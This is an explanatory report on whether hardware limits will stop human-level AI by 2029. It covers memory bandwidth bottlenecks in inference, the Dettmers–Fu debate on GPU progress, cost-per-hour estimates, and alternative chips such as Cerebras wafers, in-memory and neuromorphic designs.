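Nearly all computers keep memory and arithmetic units in separate places, an arrangement the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1945. The time and energy lost moving numbers between the two is called the von Neumann bottleneck. The Stanford University computer scientist John Hennessy gave typical energy figures in a January 2026 talk, Hennessy (2026), *Hurdles on the road to AGI*. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, and a cache is a small memory on the chip.

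| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Read from the nearest cache | 10 |
| Read from the largest cache | 100 |
| Fetch from memory outside the chip | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 13,000 to 26,000 times as much energy as an addition. These figures date from 2016 and describe ordinary memory. The high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips takes about a quarter as much energy per access, which is still several thousand times as much as an addition.

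Chips can compensate by using each number many times once it has arrived. This works in training and in reading a user's question, because the chip processes many tokens at once and applies the same parameters to all of them. Writing the answer is different, because the model can't start on a token before it has finished the previous one. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) conclude that memory and the delays between chips limit this stage, not arithmetic. Both work at Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs.

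By Hennessy's figures, arithmetic speed rose 50-fold from the second generation of TPUs to the seventh, while memory bandwidth rose 12-fold. To stay fully busy, the second-generation chip had to do about 77 operations with each byte it fetched from memory, and the seventh-generation chip has to do 312.

### Speed for one user and for many

When a model writes for a single user, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses for each new token. The highest possible speed is therefore

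tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of parameters read per token

Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* lists Nvidia's H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second and about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Suppose it runs a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each:

4.8×10¹² / 10¹¹ = 48 tokens per second

Each token takes two operations per parameter, so the chip does about 10¹³ operations a second, or 0.5% of its maximum. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the speed at which this user gets tokens, as would storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, but doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would make no difference.

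Providers solve most of this problem by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to compute every user's next token.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Share of arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 48 | 960 | 10% |
| 200 | 48 | 9,600 | 97% |
| 400 | 25 | 9,900 | 100% |

Up to about 200 users, each added user lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone's answer. Beyond that, arithmetic capacity becomes the limit, and users have to share it.

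Real systems do worse because the model also stores data on each conversation, which it must reread for every token and cannot share between users. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated that a conversation of 64,000 tokens with Llama 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, needs 15.75 gigabytes of this data. The data for 32 such users therefore takes up more memory than the model itself. This matters for human-level AI because an agent that spends a week on a project has far more to keep track of than a chatbot answering one question.

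Sharing also requires many customers. A commenter on *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, on LessWrong, pointed out that the smallest group of chips the Chinese company DeepSeek described for generating text with its V3 model has 320 GPUs. Someone who rented such a group alone would pay for all 320 GPUs.

### How the brain stores what it knows

The brain stores and processes information in the same place, so each byte is already where a signal will need it. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds perhaps 100 terabytes, or ten times as much if it has 10¹⁵ synapses.

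Holding 100 terabytes takes about 520 B200s with 192 gigabytes each. A B200 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, so together they could read all 100 terabytes about 40 times a second. A typical synapse receives a signal once a second or less, so chips with enough memory to hold a brain's contents would also have enough bandwidth to use them. The harder problem is paying for seven racks of hardware.

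This comparison favors the chips in one way, because it assumes that they read memory in a predictable order. Hennessy notes that high-bandwidth memory does not reduce latency, the delay before the first byte arrives. Current models avoid most of this delay because they use their parameters in a known order. A program that jumped unpredictably between a few active synapses, as a faithful copy of a brain might, would spend most of its time waiting for data.

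### Steps that must follow one another

Splitting a model across more chips speeds up reading, because each chip has fewer parameters to fetch. However, the chips then have to exchange results several times in each layer of the model. Davies and colleagues write the time per token as

time = the larger of (arithmetic time, memory time) + coordination time

They applied this to 128 units that are each equivalent to half a B200. For Llama 405B, with 8-bit parameters and 126 layers, the main terms are roughly

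memory: 405 gigabytes / (128 × 4 terabytes per second) = 0.79 milliseconds

coordination: 126 layers × 3 exchanges × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 milliseconds

The total of 1.36 milliseconds gives about 735 tokens a second, close to the 776 in the study. Even with infinitely fast memory, the coordination time would limit this design to about 1,760 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues conclude that better hardware can exceed 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or other changes to the algorithms.

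People speak at about three or four tokens a second, so the present limit of 776 tokens a second is some 200 times as fast. At that speed, the model goes through almost 98,000 layers one after another each second, while a neuron can fire only a few hundred times. Current chips therefore run sequential steps fast enough for most mental work. Long reasoning still keeps people waiting, since a model writing 42 tokens a second, a typical speed on a shared system, takes 40 minutes to produce 100,000 tokens. But many of the problems that need that much reasoning would take a person longer.

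The need to run rounds in sequence is a more serious limit in training. In reinforcement learning, each round of attempts has to finish before the next can start, so, as Nesov notes, slow attempts leave time for fewer rounds in a few months. A four-month training run can fit about 360 rounds if each attempt takes eight hours, but only 17 if each takes a week, however many chips work in parallel.

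Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, treat the time AI needs to learn new skills as a major obstacle. They estimate a 40% chance that, if the basic algorithms exist, someone will find a way by 2043 for AI to learn faster than people do, because people learn many skills through years of trial and error. Faster chips shorten the time a model spends writing in each attempt, but not the wait for a customer to reply or a laboratory culture to grow, so this problem would remain on any hardware.

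### Dettmers's case that progress is about to end

Tim Dettmers, now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is an expert on running models with fewer bits per number. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, December 2025) is the best-known recent argument that hardware will stop AI short of human level. It runs as follows:

1. Computation is physical. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but moving data improves more slowly, because a larger memory is necessarily further from the arithmetic units. A company could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but memory could not supply it with data.
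2. GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. Since then engineers have added features that work only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up copying data within the chip, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. None of importance is left.
3. Better racks and data centres can still help, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to absorb that growth. Now costs have to grow exponentially instead, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.
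5. True AGI would have to do physical work as well, and the data to train robots is too expensive to collect.

He also considers the transformer close to the best design physics allows, so he does not expect a new kind of model to solve the problem.

The point about data movement is correct, as the figures from Hennessy and from Ma and Patterson show. The claim of a 2018 peak is much weaker. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates Nvidia's first 16-bit hardware and first high-bandwidth memory to 2016, and its first tensor cores to 2017. Three of the features Dettmers lists as later additions were therefore in use before the supposed peak.

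Arithmetic per dollar has also kept rising. The V100, released in 2017 with all three features, offered about 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second per $1,000. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 offered nearly nine times as many per dollar at the same precision, so the gain does not come from using fewer bits.

Dettmers is much closer to the truth about memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to 102 Nvidia GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and found that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by 41% a year while memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8%. Over seven years, those rates multiply arithmetic per dollar by eleven and bandwidth per dollar by only 1.7. Ma and Patterson report that, for high-bandwidth memory alone, the price per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025. Someone who cares mainly about how fast a model writes for a single user could reasonably say that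 GPUs have hardly become better value.

Lower precision has made up for some of this, since a parameter stored in 4 bits needs a quarter of the bandwidth of one stored in 16. But Dettmers, whose research helped establish how far precision can be reduced, is probably right that few gains remain from reducing it further.

### Fu's reply and the evidence of 2026

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California San Diego, answered Dettmers within days. He is also vice president of kernels (the small programs that run directly on GPUs) at the cloud company Together AI, which therefore has a commercial interest in the value of better software. His employer's summary, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), gives these arguments:

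- Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' rated arithmetic, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest.
- Training with 4-bit numbers would increase speed again.
- Models lag behind hardware. Those available in December 2025 had learned on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest had yet to show what they could do.
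- AI is already useful for hard work such as writing GPU kernels with a person's guidance.

Meta's numbers support the 20% figure. Meta said it trained Llama 4 Behemoth on H100s using 8-bit numbers, at 390 trillion operations a second per GPU, as Nesov reports. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion, so Meta achieved just under 20% of the rated speed.

Suppose software doubles that to 40%. The B300, Nvidia's top GPU of 2025, is rated about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so switching to 4-bit numbers as well would make training about six times as fast. That equals about 17 months of growth at the recent rate of 3.6-fold a year. Like the features on Dettmers's list, these gains work only once, but 17 months is nearly half of the three years left.

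Fu's case is weaker for inference. An H200 serving one user has a utilization of 0.5% because its memory can't supply data fast enough, and no kernel can increase the memory's bandwidth. Low utilization in inference is therefore partly evidence for Dettmers's view of data movement. Software can help by processing more users' requests together or storing less data for each conversation, but it can't recover all the unused capacity.

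The models of 2026 support Fu's claim about the lag. According to Huang, OpenAI trained Astra on the kind of cluster Fu had in mind, and AI made its largest advances in mathematics that year. Dettmers had written that the gains from scaling in 2025 were unimpressive and that 2026 and 2027 would have to go better, and 2026 did. Some of the improvement may have come from fixing problems in pretraining rather than from new chips, so it does not prove that hardware was the cause.

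The newest chips also moved data faster. According to Ma and Patterson, Nvidia's Rubin generation uses eight stacks of a new memory called HBM4. Each stack provides 2 terabytes a second, for a total of about 16, twice the bandwidth of a B200. Dettmers had allowed for better memory as an exception, but doubling bandwidth is the most valuable change a chip can have for generating text.

He has predicted an early end before. A comment in a 2021 LessWrong discussion, *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, quotes him as expecting hard physical limits "within a couple of years". His current deadline, December 2027, has not passed. Even if he is right this time, a halt in chip design in 2027 would have little effect on the hardware running in 2029, because new chips take about two years to fill data centres.

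His worry about exponential cost may come true somewhat later than he expects. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis published on LessWrong, estimates that the cost of the largest training system grows 2.35-fold a year. Starting from OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at $22 billion to $28 billion, the cost would reach $140 billion for a 2028 system, which is barely plausible, and $770 billion by 2030, which is implausible unless AI has become far more valuable. On those figures, scaling could continue at the present pace until about Kurzweil's deadline, but not much longer.

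The two researchers disagree less about how useful AI is. In a January 2026 debate, The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both urged people to use AI agents. Fu said that agents had become good enough to help with GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming. By September, Dettmers wrote in *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) that research that used to take a year of engineering and experiments now took weeks, sometimes days.

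Dettmers's conclusion that AGI will never happen depends heavily on including physical work, which Kurzweil's written definition leaves out. Dettmers has given good reasons to expect slower hardware progress in the 2030s, but he has not shown that AI will fall short of an educated adult at desk work by 2029.

### What an hour of human-level AI would cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the strictest argument about cost. Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They asked whether AI, including robots, would do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They estimated a 16% chance that running costs would fall that low and a 0.4% chance that all their conditions would be met.

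Their calculation starts from what a dollar bought in 2023, which was about 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an hour:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s: 10¹⁵ / (4×10¹⁴) = $2.50 an hour

10²⁰ FLOP/s: 10²⁰ / (4×10¹⁴) = $250,000 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the brain's computing at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's 2015 figure, and so judged that hardware was about 100,000 times too expensive. They expected it to improve at most about 100-fold in fifteen years. They gave an 80% chance that AI's computing needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. Their result depends almost entirely on the brain estimate. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is used instead, a brain's worth of computing already cost a tenth of their $25 limit when they wrote.

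Prices have fallen since then. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of a Grace Blackwell rack, including its share of the building, at about $55,000 per chip. Each chip runs at 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Over four years of constant use, that cost is about $1.60 an hour. Adding 50% for electricity, staff and repairs brings it to $2.40, so a dollar now buys about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an hour. If price-performance grows by 40% to 50% a year, a dollar will buy about three times as much by the end of 2029.

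The last column of the table assumes that memory delays and idle time leave the chips doing only 5% of their rated work.

| Computing needed, FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2023 | Late 2026 | End of 2029 | End of 2029, at 5% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | $1 | $0.33 | $7 |
| 10¹⁶ | $25 | $10 | $3.30 | $67 |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $100 | $33 | $670 |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $100,000 | $33,000 | $670,000 |

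Electricity is not the main expense. According to Hennessy's slides, a data centre uses 1,000 to 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. At the top of that range, it would draw 200 kilowatts, which would cost about $16 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What AI work costs now

The Nvidia study lets us estimate what current models cost to run. Its 128 units are equivalent to 64 Blackwell chips, which cost about $154 an hour at an hourly price of $2.40 per chip. The table shows the cost of running Llama 405B under the study's idealized conditions.

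| Use of the 64 chips | Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Cost per user per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, at top speed | 1 | 776 | $154 |
| Conversations of 128,000 tokens | 380 | 42 | $0.40 |
| Conversations of 4,000 tokens | 12,000 | 28 | About 1 cent |

Real systems cost several times more, and the leading models of 2026 are probably larger. Customers also pay for research, idle chips and profit. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so an agent writing 42 tokens a second would produce about 151,000 tokens an hour and cost $3.80. Reading files and web pages could double or triple that, to around $10 an hour.

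That is already far below the wage of most office workers in rich countries, and the agent may do several hours of a person's work in that time. Reviewing the agent's work can cost more than running the agent. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each hour of the agent's output, the review costs $12.50. For current AI, making the model more reliable would therefore often save more money than a faster chip.

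These prices do not show what a human-level AI would cost, since it might need a much larger model or much longer reasoning. But it could use much more computing than today's agents and still be affordable. With ten times as much, it would cost about $100 an hour at current prices, and about a third of that by the end of 2029.

### Which standards depend on the price

Kurzweil's written definition has no price limit, so expensive chips could make his forecast wrong only if nobody could afford to run the AI. Even if the AI needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a thousand hours of testing in 2029 would cost between $33 million and $670 million. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres could pay that to prove it had built the first human-level AI.

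LEAP's standard does limit the AI's cost, to five times that of equivalent human labour. If a professional costs $50 an hour, the AI may cost up to $250 an hour. An AI that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would meet that limit in 2029 even at 5% utilization. One that needs 10¹⁷ would meet it only if the software achieved at least 13% utilization, so the von Neumann bottleneck could determine whether it qualified. One that needs 10²⁰ would exceed the limit by a factor of more than a hundred, even at full utilization.

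The $25 limit of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is ten times stricter. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, no improvement in utilization would be enough to meet it by 2029, and at 10¹⁶, utilization would have to be about 13%. Chip cost is therefore a serious objection to the prediction of cheap human-level AI in every office by 2029, if such an AI needs at least ten times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. It is a weak objection to Kurzweil's forecast that such an AI will exist.

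## Judging the case for new processors and systems

Some engineers think that human-level AI needs a different kind of machine, one that processes data where it is stored, as the brain does. They are right that the brain runs on about 20 watts and stores information in the same place it processes signals, while a GPU generating text for a single user spends nearly all its time waiting for data. An AI that worked at one job for months would need to keep even more in memory than today's agents do. If every new ability adds to the traffic between memory and processor, AI could become too slow or too expensive before it matched a person, however much arithmetic its chips could do.

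### Who makes the argument and what they sell

*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new silicon architecture modelled on the brain. Tan compared the brain, which uses 20 watts, with today's AI racks, which draw thousands of times as much. Intel sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so it would gain from a change that made GPUs obsolete.

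Others want hardware made specifically for AGI. A survey of chip technologies, *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (2020), argued that designers would have to move from chips for particular applications to chips for general intelligence. SingularityNET partnered with the chip company Simuli.ai to develop an "AGI board". Its founder is Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularised the term AGI. Silicon Semiconductor reported that a SingularityNET spin-off, TrueAGI, would use the board to sell AGI as a service to businesses.

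Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, makes the narrower claim that GPUs calculate quickly but waste time and power moving data from chip to chip. He could be right even if GPUs are good enough for human-level AI. All these people would profit from new hardware, so outsiders' measurements deserve more weight than the companies' own.

### Three tests for a new kind of hardware

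Any candidate should pass three tests before it changes a forecast for 2029:

1. Does it relieve a measured bottleneck? When a model writes text, the usual limits are memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delays between chips. Faster arithmetic alone helps very little.
2. Does it run the models that work? Today that means transformers and their close relatives, with up to trillions of parameters.
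3. Can manufacturers make enough of it before 2030? A demonstration might need only one system, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips.

It also matters whether someone is calling new hardware required or only useful. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose digital computer can run any program that another one can, so a new chip can't give an AI an ability that is impossible on GPUs. It can do the same work faster, more cheaply, or with less energy. New hardware is required only if GPUs would be too slow or expensive for anyone to train or run a human-level AI on them by the deadline.

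### Specialised AI chips

The most successful alternatives to GPUs are chips designed only for neural networks, such as Google's TPUs. A TPU contains a grid of thousands of multipliers. Each number enters at the edge of the grid and passes from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads it once and uses it many times. This saves much of the energy that an ordinary processor uses to fetch instructions and store intermediate results.

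These chips easily pass the tests for models and quantity. Amazon's own chips fill New Carlisle, the largest operating AI data centre by power. But most specialised chips still store a model's parameters in separate high-bandwidth memory, so they have the same bottleneck as GPUs when generating text. The hardware totals projected for 2029 already include these chips, so adding them separately would count them twice.

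### Chips that keep parameters on board

A more radical design stores the model in SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up much more space per byte than ordinary memory, so a normal chip can hold only a small part of a large model.

Cerebras gets around this by making one enormous chip from a whole wafer, a thin disc of silicon that manufacturers usually cut into many chips. *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the chip's area as 56 times that of Nvidia's largest. The chip holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which it can read at 21 million gigabytes a second, about a thousand times the bandwidth of a GPU's memory.

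Cerebras now runs one of OpenAI's leading models this way. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second. In Cerebras's own July 2026 test on a set of office tasks, its service finished 5.6 times as fast as OpenAI's standard service for the same model, with no loss of quality. The chip accounts for only part of the gain, because a standard service also slows each user down by sharing its hardware among many people.

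The same company advertises a larger speed difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 2,500 exam questions in 11 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took 78 hours. That comparison is much less useful for judging hardware, because the two models may write very different amounts of text before they answer.

Nvidia has bought into the same idea. It paid $20 billion for technology from Groq, another maker of SRAM chips, while its rival AMD chose a partnership, as Amir (2026), in *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*, reported. Le Fil IA's *Avec Groq 3 LPX en pleine production, NVIDIA étend Vera Rubin* (2026) gives a result from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX wrote 3,400 tokens a second, four times as many as the best alternative on the market. The model was Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. At one byte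 each, reading all of them for every token takes

31×10⁹ bytes × 3,400 = 1.05×10¹⁴ bytes per second

That is the memory bandwidth of about 13 B200s, so this kind of chip clearly relieves a real bottleneck.

The weakness is capacity. Ma and Patterson call SRAM-only designs insufficient, because language models soon outgrew the chips of both Cerebras and Groq, and both companies had to add external memory. Cerebras's answer is to use many wafers. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, works through an example with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model with about 3 trillion parameters:

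1. At four bits per parameter, the model fills 1.5 terabytes. Divided among 93 layers, that is about 16 gigabytes per layer.
2. In 69 of the layers, the data stored for each conversation stay small however long it gets. Two of these layers fit on a wafer, so they need 35 wafers.
3. The other 24 layers store data on every token of every conversation. Each gets a wafer of its own, with the spare 28 gigabytes for those data.
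4. The total is 59 wafers. Results pass from one wafer to the next in about two millionths of a second.

The 59 transfers add about 0.12 milliseconds per token. If that were the only delay, the system would be able to produce about 8,500 tokens a second. Delays between chips therefore limit speed much less than in the 128-unit GPU design, where they limited Llama 405B to about 1,760 tokens a second.

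However, 59 wafers contain as much silicon as 3,300 of Nvidia's largest chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs contains 144 such chips and could hold nine copies of the same model. Customers have to value speed highly to pay for so much silicon. The problem may persist, since SRAM per square millimetre did not increase between the last two generations of manufacturing, according to 虎嗅网.

虎嗅网 describes the company's $60 billion valuation as a bet on distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. A model with 120 billion parameters would fit on two wafers at four bits per parameter. Unless a model of that size soon matches the leading ones, SRAM chips will probably remain a premium option for people who need answers quickly.

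Speed could also improve training. If chips like these made every attempt 5.6 times as fast, a four-month run of reinforcement learning with eight-hour rounds could fit about 2,000 rounds instead of 360. This is the most plausible way for new processors to affect the capability of 2029's models and not only their price.

### Memory on top of or beside the processor

Chipmakers can also move ordinary memory closer to the processor. High-bandwidth memory is already a step in this direction, with thin memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data travel a few millimetres through thousands of parallel connections. Ma and Patterson list a bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second for a stack in 2013 and 2,048 for one in 2026, a 16-fold gain.

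Ma and Patterson recommend going further by stacking memory and logic vertically. One version puts processing circuits into the bottom layer of an existing memory stack. The bandwidth stays the same, but moving data takes a half to a third of the power because the path is shorter. A custom design could add many more vertical connections and raise the bandwidth too. The main difficulty is heat, since a stack has less surface for cooling than the same chips laid flat. They suggest running the logic slowly, which does little harm when a model writes text because that stage needs little arithmetic.

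Putting the processor inside the memory chip would save even more energy, but it makes software much harder to write. Each small processor can reach only its own section of memory, typically 32 to 64 megabytes, so Kimi K3 would have to be split into 23,000 to 47,000 pieces that rarely needed data from each other. With separate chips placed close together, each piece can be about 16 to 32 gigabytes, so 47 to 94 pieces are enough. Ma and Patterson write that they found the software too difficult in their experience with in-memory processors for large language models. They think such processors could work better in phones, which run much smaller models for one user.

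To increase memory capacity, they propose high-bandwidth flash, which would stack the kind of memory that phones use to store photos. The table compares one stack of this flash with a current stack of high-bandwidth memory.

| Per stack | High-bandwidth flash | High-bandwidth memory (HBM4) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 gigabytes | 48 gigabytes |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 gigabytes a second | 1,638 gigabytes a second |
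| Power | Up to 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Delay before data arrive | Microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Number of rewrites before wear | Low | High |

Three flash stacks could hold all of Kimi K3, which would otherwise need 32 stacks. But because a flash stack has ten times the capacity with the same bandwidth, reading all of it takes ten times as long, about 0.3 seconds instead of 0.03. Flash therefore suits models that use only a few of their parameters for each token, as many large models now do. It would hold the parameters, which don't change while the model runs, but not the data that change with every token of a conversation.

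All of these ideas address measured bottlenecks and run existing models, but they may not arrive in time. SanDisk only recently proposed high-bandwidth flash, and the figures above are rough specifications, not results from a working data centre.

### Analogue computing inside memory

An analogue memory chip uses the laws of electricity to do the arithmetic. Each parameter is the conductance of a tiny device, which measures how easily current flows through it. A voltage represents each input. The current through a device equals voltage times conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up:

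output current = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + ...

With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 5 millionths of a siemens, the output is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 millionths of an ampere. The chip has done two multiplications and an addition without moving a parameter. A grid of such devices can do thousands of these operations at once.

The gains can be very large on a suitable task. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a chip from a Peking University team that stores data and computes in a single array. It was up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 at modelling brain structures. The A100 dates from 2020, three generations before Nvidia's Rubin, and the task was very different from running a language model. *China unveils memristor chip for real-time neural dynamics* (Yu, 2026) lists the chip's intended uses as real-time brain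 modelling, brain-computer interfaces and the diagnosis of brain diseases.

Analogue values are also imprecise. Conductances drift with time and temperature, and errors pass through dozens of layers in a large model. Converting the currents back into digital numbers takes energy and space, which cancels part of the saving. Analogue chips reduce the movement of data, but nobody has shown that they can run the leading models at scale.

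Some devices are much further from use. *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins* (Uko, 2026) describes a flexible, printed array of 10 by 10 artificial synapses. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, a trillion times as many. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings, or ten years even if researchers doubled the number every three months. The inventors want to make recyclable and wearable electronics, for which a hundred synapses may be a reasonable start, but the device is poor evidence in arguments about AGI.

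### Neuromorphic systems

Neuromorphic chips save energy because their artificial neurons stay idle until a pulse arrives. Parts of the network that receive no pulses do almost no computing.

Several groups have joined many such chips into research machines, including Intel with Hala Point and Zhejiang University with its Darwin series. SpiNNaker2, from Dresden and Manchester, uses many small programmable processors, so it can run ordinary neural networks as well as spiking ones. IBM's NorthPole is often grouped with these systems, but it is a digital chip that runs ordinary networks without spikes. It keeps memory beside each processing core, which makes it closer to the SRAM chips of Cerebras and Groq.

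Brain-like chips have had their best results on narrow tasks with few signals. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that one such chip solved problems with 10,000 times fewer calculations. Movement control suits this hardware because most sensors detect no change at most moments. Transformers suit it less well because nearly every number in their active layers changes with every token. Developers would have to convert the model to spikes, which can make it less accurate, or train a spiking model from the start, and no spiking model comes close to the leading language models.

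Robots are a more promising market than data centres. *WRC2026* (魏, 2026), a Chinese report from the World Robot Conference, describes brain-like computing entering robots through sensing and low-level control. Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked there whether the world could supply enough electricity for 1 billion to 10 billion humanoid robots with today's computing methods. A billion robots each running a 1,000-watt GPU all day would need 1,000 gigawatts, about twice what the United States generates on average. At the brain's 20 watts each, they would need 20 gigawatts. This is a strong argument for efficient chips if robots become that common, but it doesn't apply to the first human-level AI, which could do desk work from a data centre.

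### Computing with light or noise

Optical chips do arithmetic with light. A component that lets through 60% of a beam multiplies the beam's brightness by 0.6, and a detector that receives several beams adds up their brightness. Light can do this very quickly and with little heat.

Even infinitely fast optical arithmetic would not make a language model write text faster for a single user, though, because the model's parameters would still have to be read from electronic memory and converted from electrical signals to light. Light is much more useful for carrying data between racks, as optical fibre already does in every large data centre.

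A few start-ups build chips that compute with random physical noise. Heat makes the voltage in a circuit fluctuate, and these chips shape the fluctuations into random samples with the right probabilities. An ordinary computer has to calculate such samples. The chips could help with problems that consist mainly of sampling, but a language model needs very little randomness. A model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations to calculate the probabilities for the next token, then needs one random number to choose the token. The chips would speed up a negligible part of this work unless researchers also replaced the model with one designed around sampling.

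Neither kind of chip is known to have trained or run a leading model, so even a very good prototype in 2027 would have little time to affect the forecast.

### Goertzel's AGI board

The board from SingularityNET and Simuli.ai was meant for a different kind of AI, which stores knowledge as a graph, or network of linked facts. Information Age's *AGI hardware in progress to speed up development of artificial general intelligence* describes two chips. One would search the graph both breadth-first, checking all the neighbours of a fact before going further, and depth-first, following a single chain of facts as far as it goes. The other would process data patterns with fewer processors than usual.

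The board could relieve a bottleneck in Goertzel's software, because graph searches jump unpredictably through memory and GPUs handle this badly. But today's leading models do not depend on graph searches, so the board would do little for them. Its value for reaching human-level AI by 2029 therefore depends on Goertzel's software overtaking those models.

Goertzel's own plans are good evidence that the board is not required. Digital Trends reports that SingularityNET's supercomputer for AGI uses Nvidia H200 and Blackwell chips. Goertzel said that his methods reduce the need for computing "somewhat" but that he still needed large supercomputers. In a 2024 talk covered in *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024), he also expected an individual computer to have roughly the computing power of a brain by 2029 or 2030, based on exponential progress,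 not on a special board.

### Making many chips work as one

Much of the recent progress in AI hardware has come from connecting chips. Kimi K3 is too large to fit in the memory of a single B200, but in a rack of 72, the GPUs can use one another's memory over very fast links. Together they have 13.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second, enough to read all of Kimi K3 about 384 times a second.

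Engineers can also combine processors, using GPUs for the arithmetic of processing a prompt and SRAM chips for generating the answer. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a service that uses AMD GPUs for the prompts and Cerebras wafers for the answers. On November 14, the service produced five times as much output per megawatt as the wafers alone, at the same speed for each user.

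This fivefold gain is over an all-Cerebras system, not over GPUs. It suggests that the wafers had been using most of their capacity to process prompts, which GPUs do more cheaply. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, is also much smaller than the leading ones. Still, mixed systems are spreading quickly. In December 2026 Nvidia announced a partnership with Cerebras in which Nvidia's Blackwell racks process the prompts, and the companies plan to combine their next generations of hardware in 2027. Nvidia now sells GPUs for use with processors presented as alternatives to them, so the choice between old and new processors is less stark than the public argument suggests.

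Ma and Patterson's last proposal is to redesign the network to reduce delay. Data centre networks are built mostly for bandwidth, because training moves huge blocks of data. A model writing text sends many small messages, so delay matters more. Chips could connect through fewer intermediate steps, and switches could add up results on the way instead of sending them all to one processor. A system might even use an old result when a message arrives late, if the answer is still good enough. These changes need no new kind of processor, so companies could adopt them sooner than most of the alternatives.

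### How long new hardware takes

Past examples show how much time passes between an idea and its use in large AI systems.

| Technology | Early date | Later date | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 2013: first stacks | 2016: Nvidia's first GPU with it | 3 years |
| Cerebras wafers | 2016: team begins work | 2019: first working product | 3 years |
| Cerebras wafers | 2019: first working product | 2026: OpenAI contract worth over $10 billion | 7 years |
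| Processors inside memory | 1997 or earlier: research designs | 2021: Samsung presents a version for high-bandwidth memory | At least 24 years |
| Blackwell racks | 2024: first racks | 2026: OpenAI releases Astra, trained on them | 2 years |

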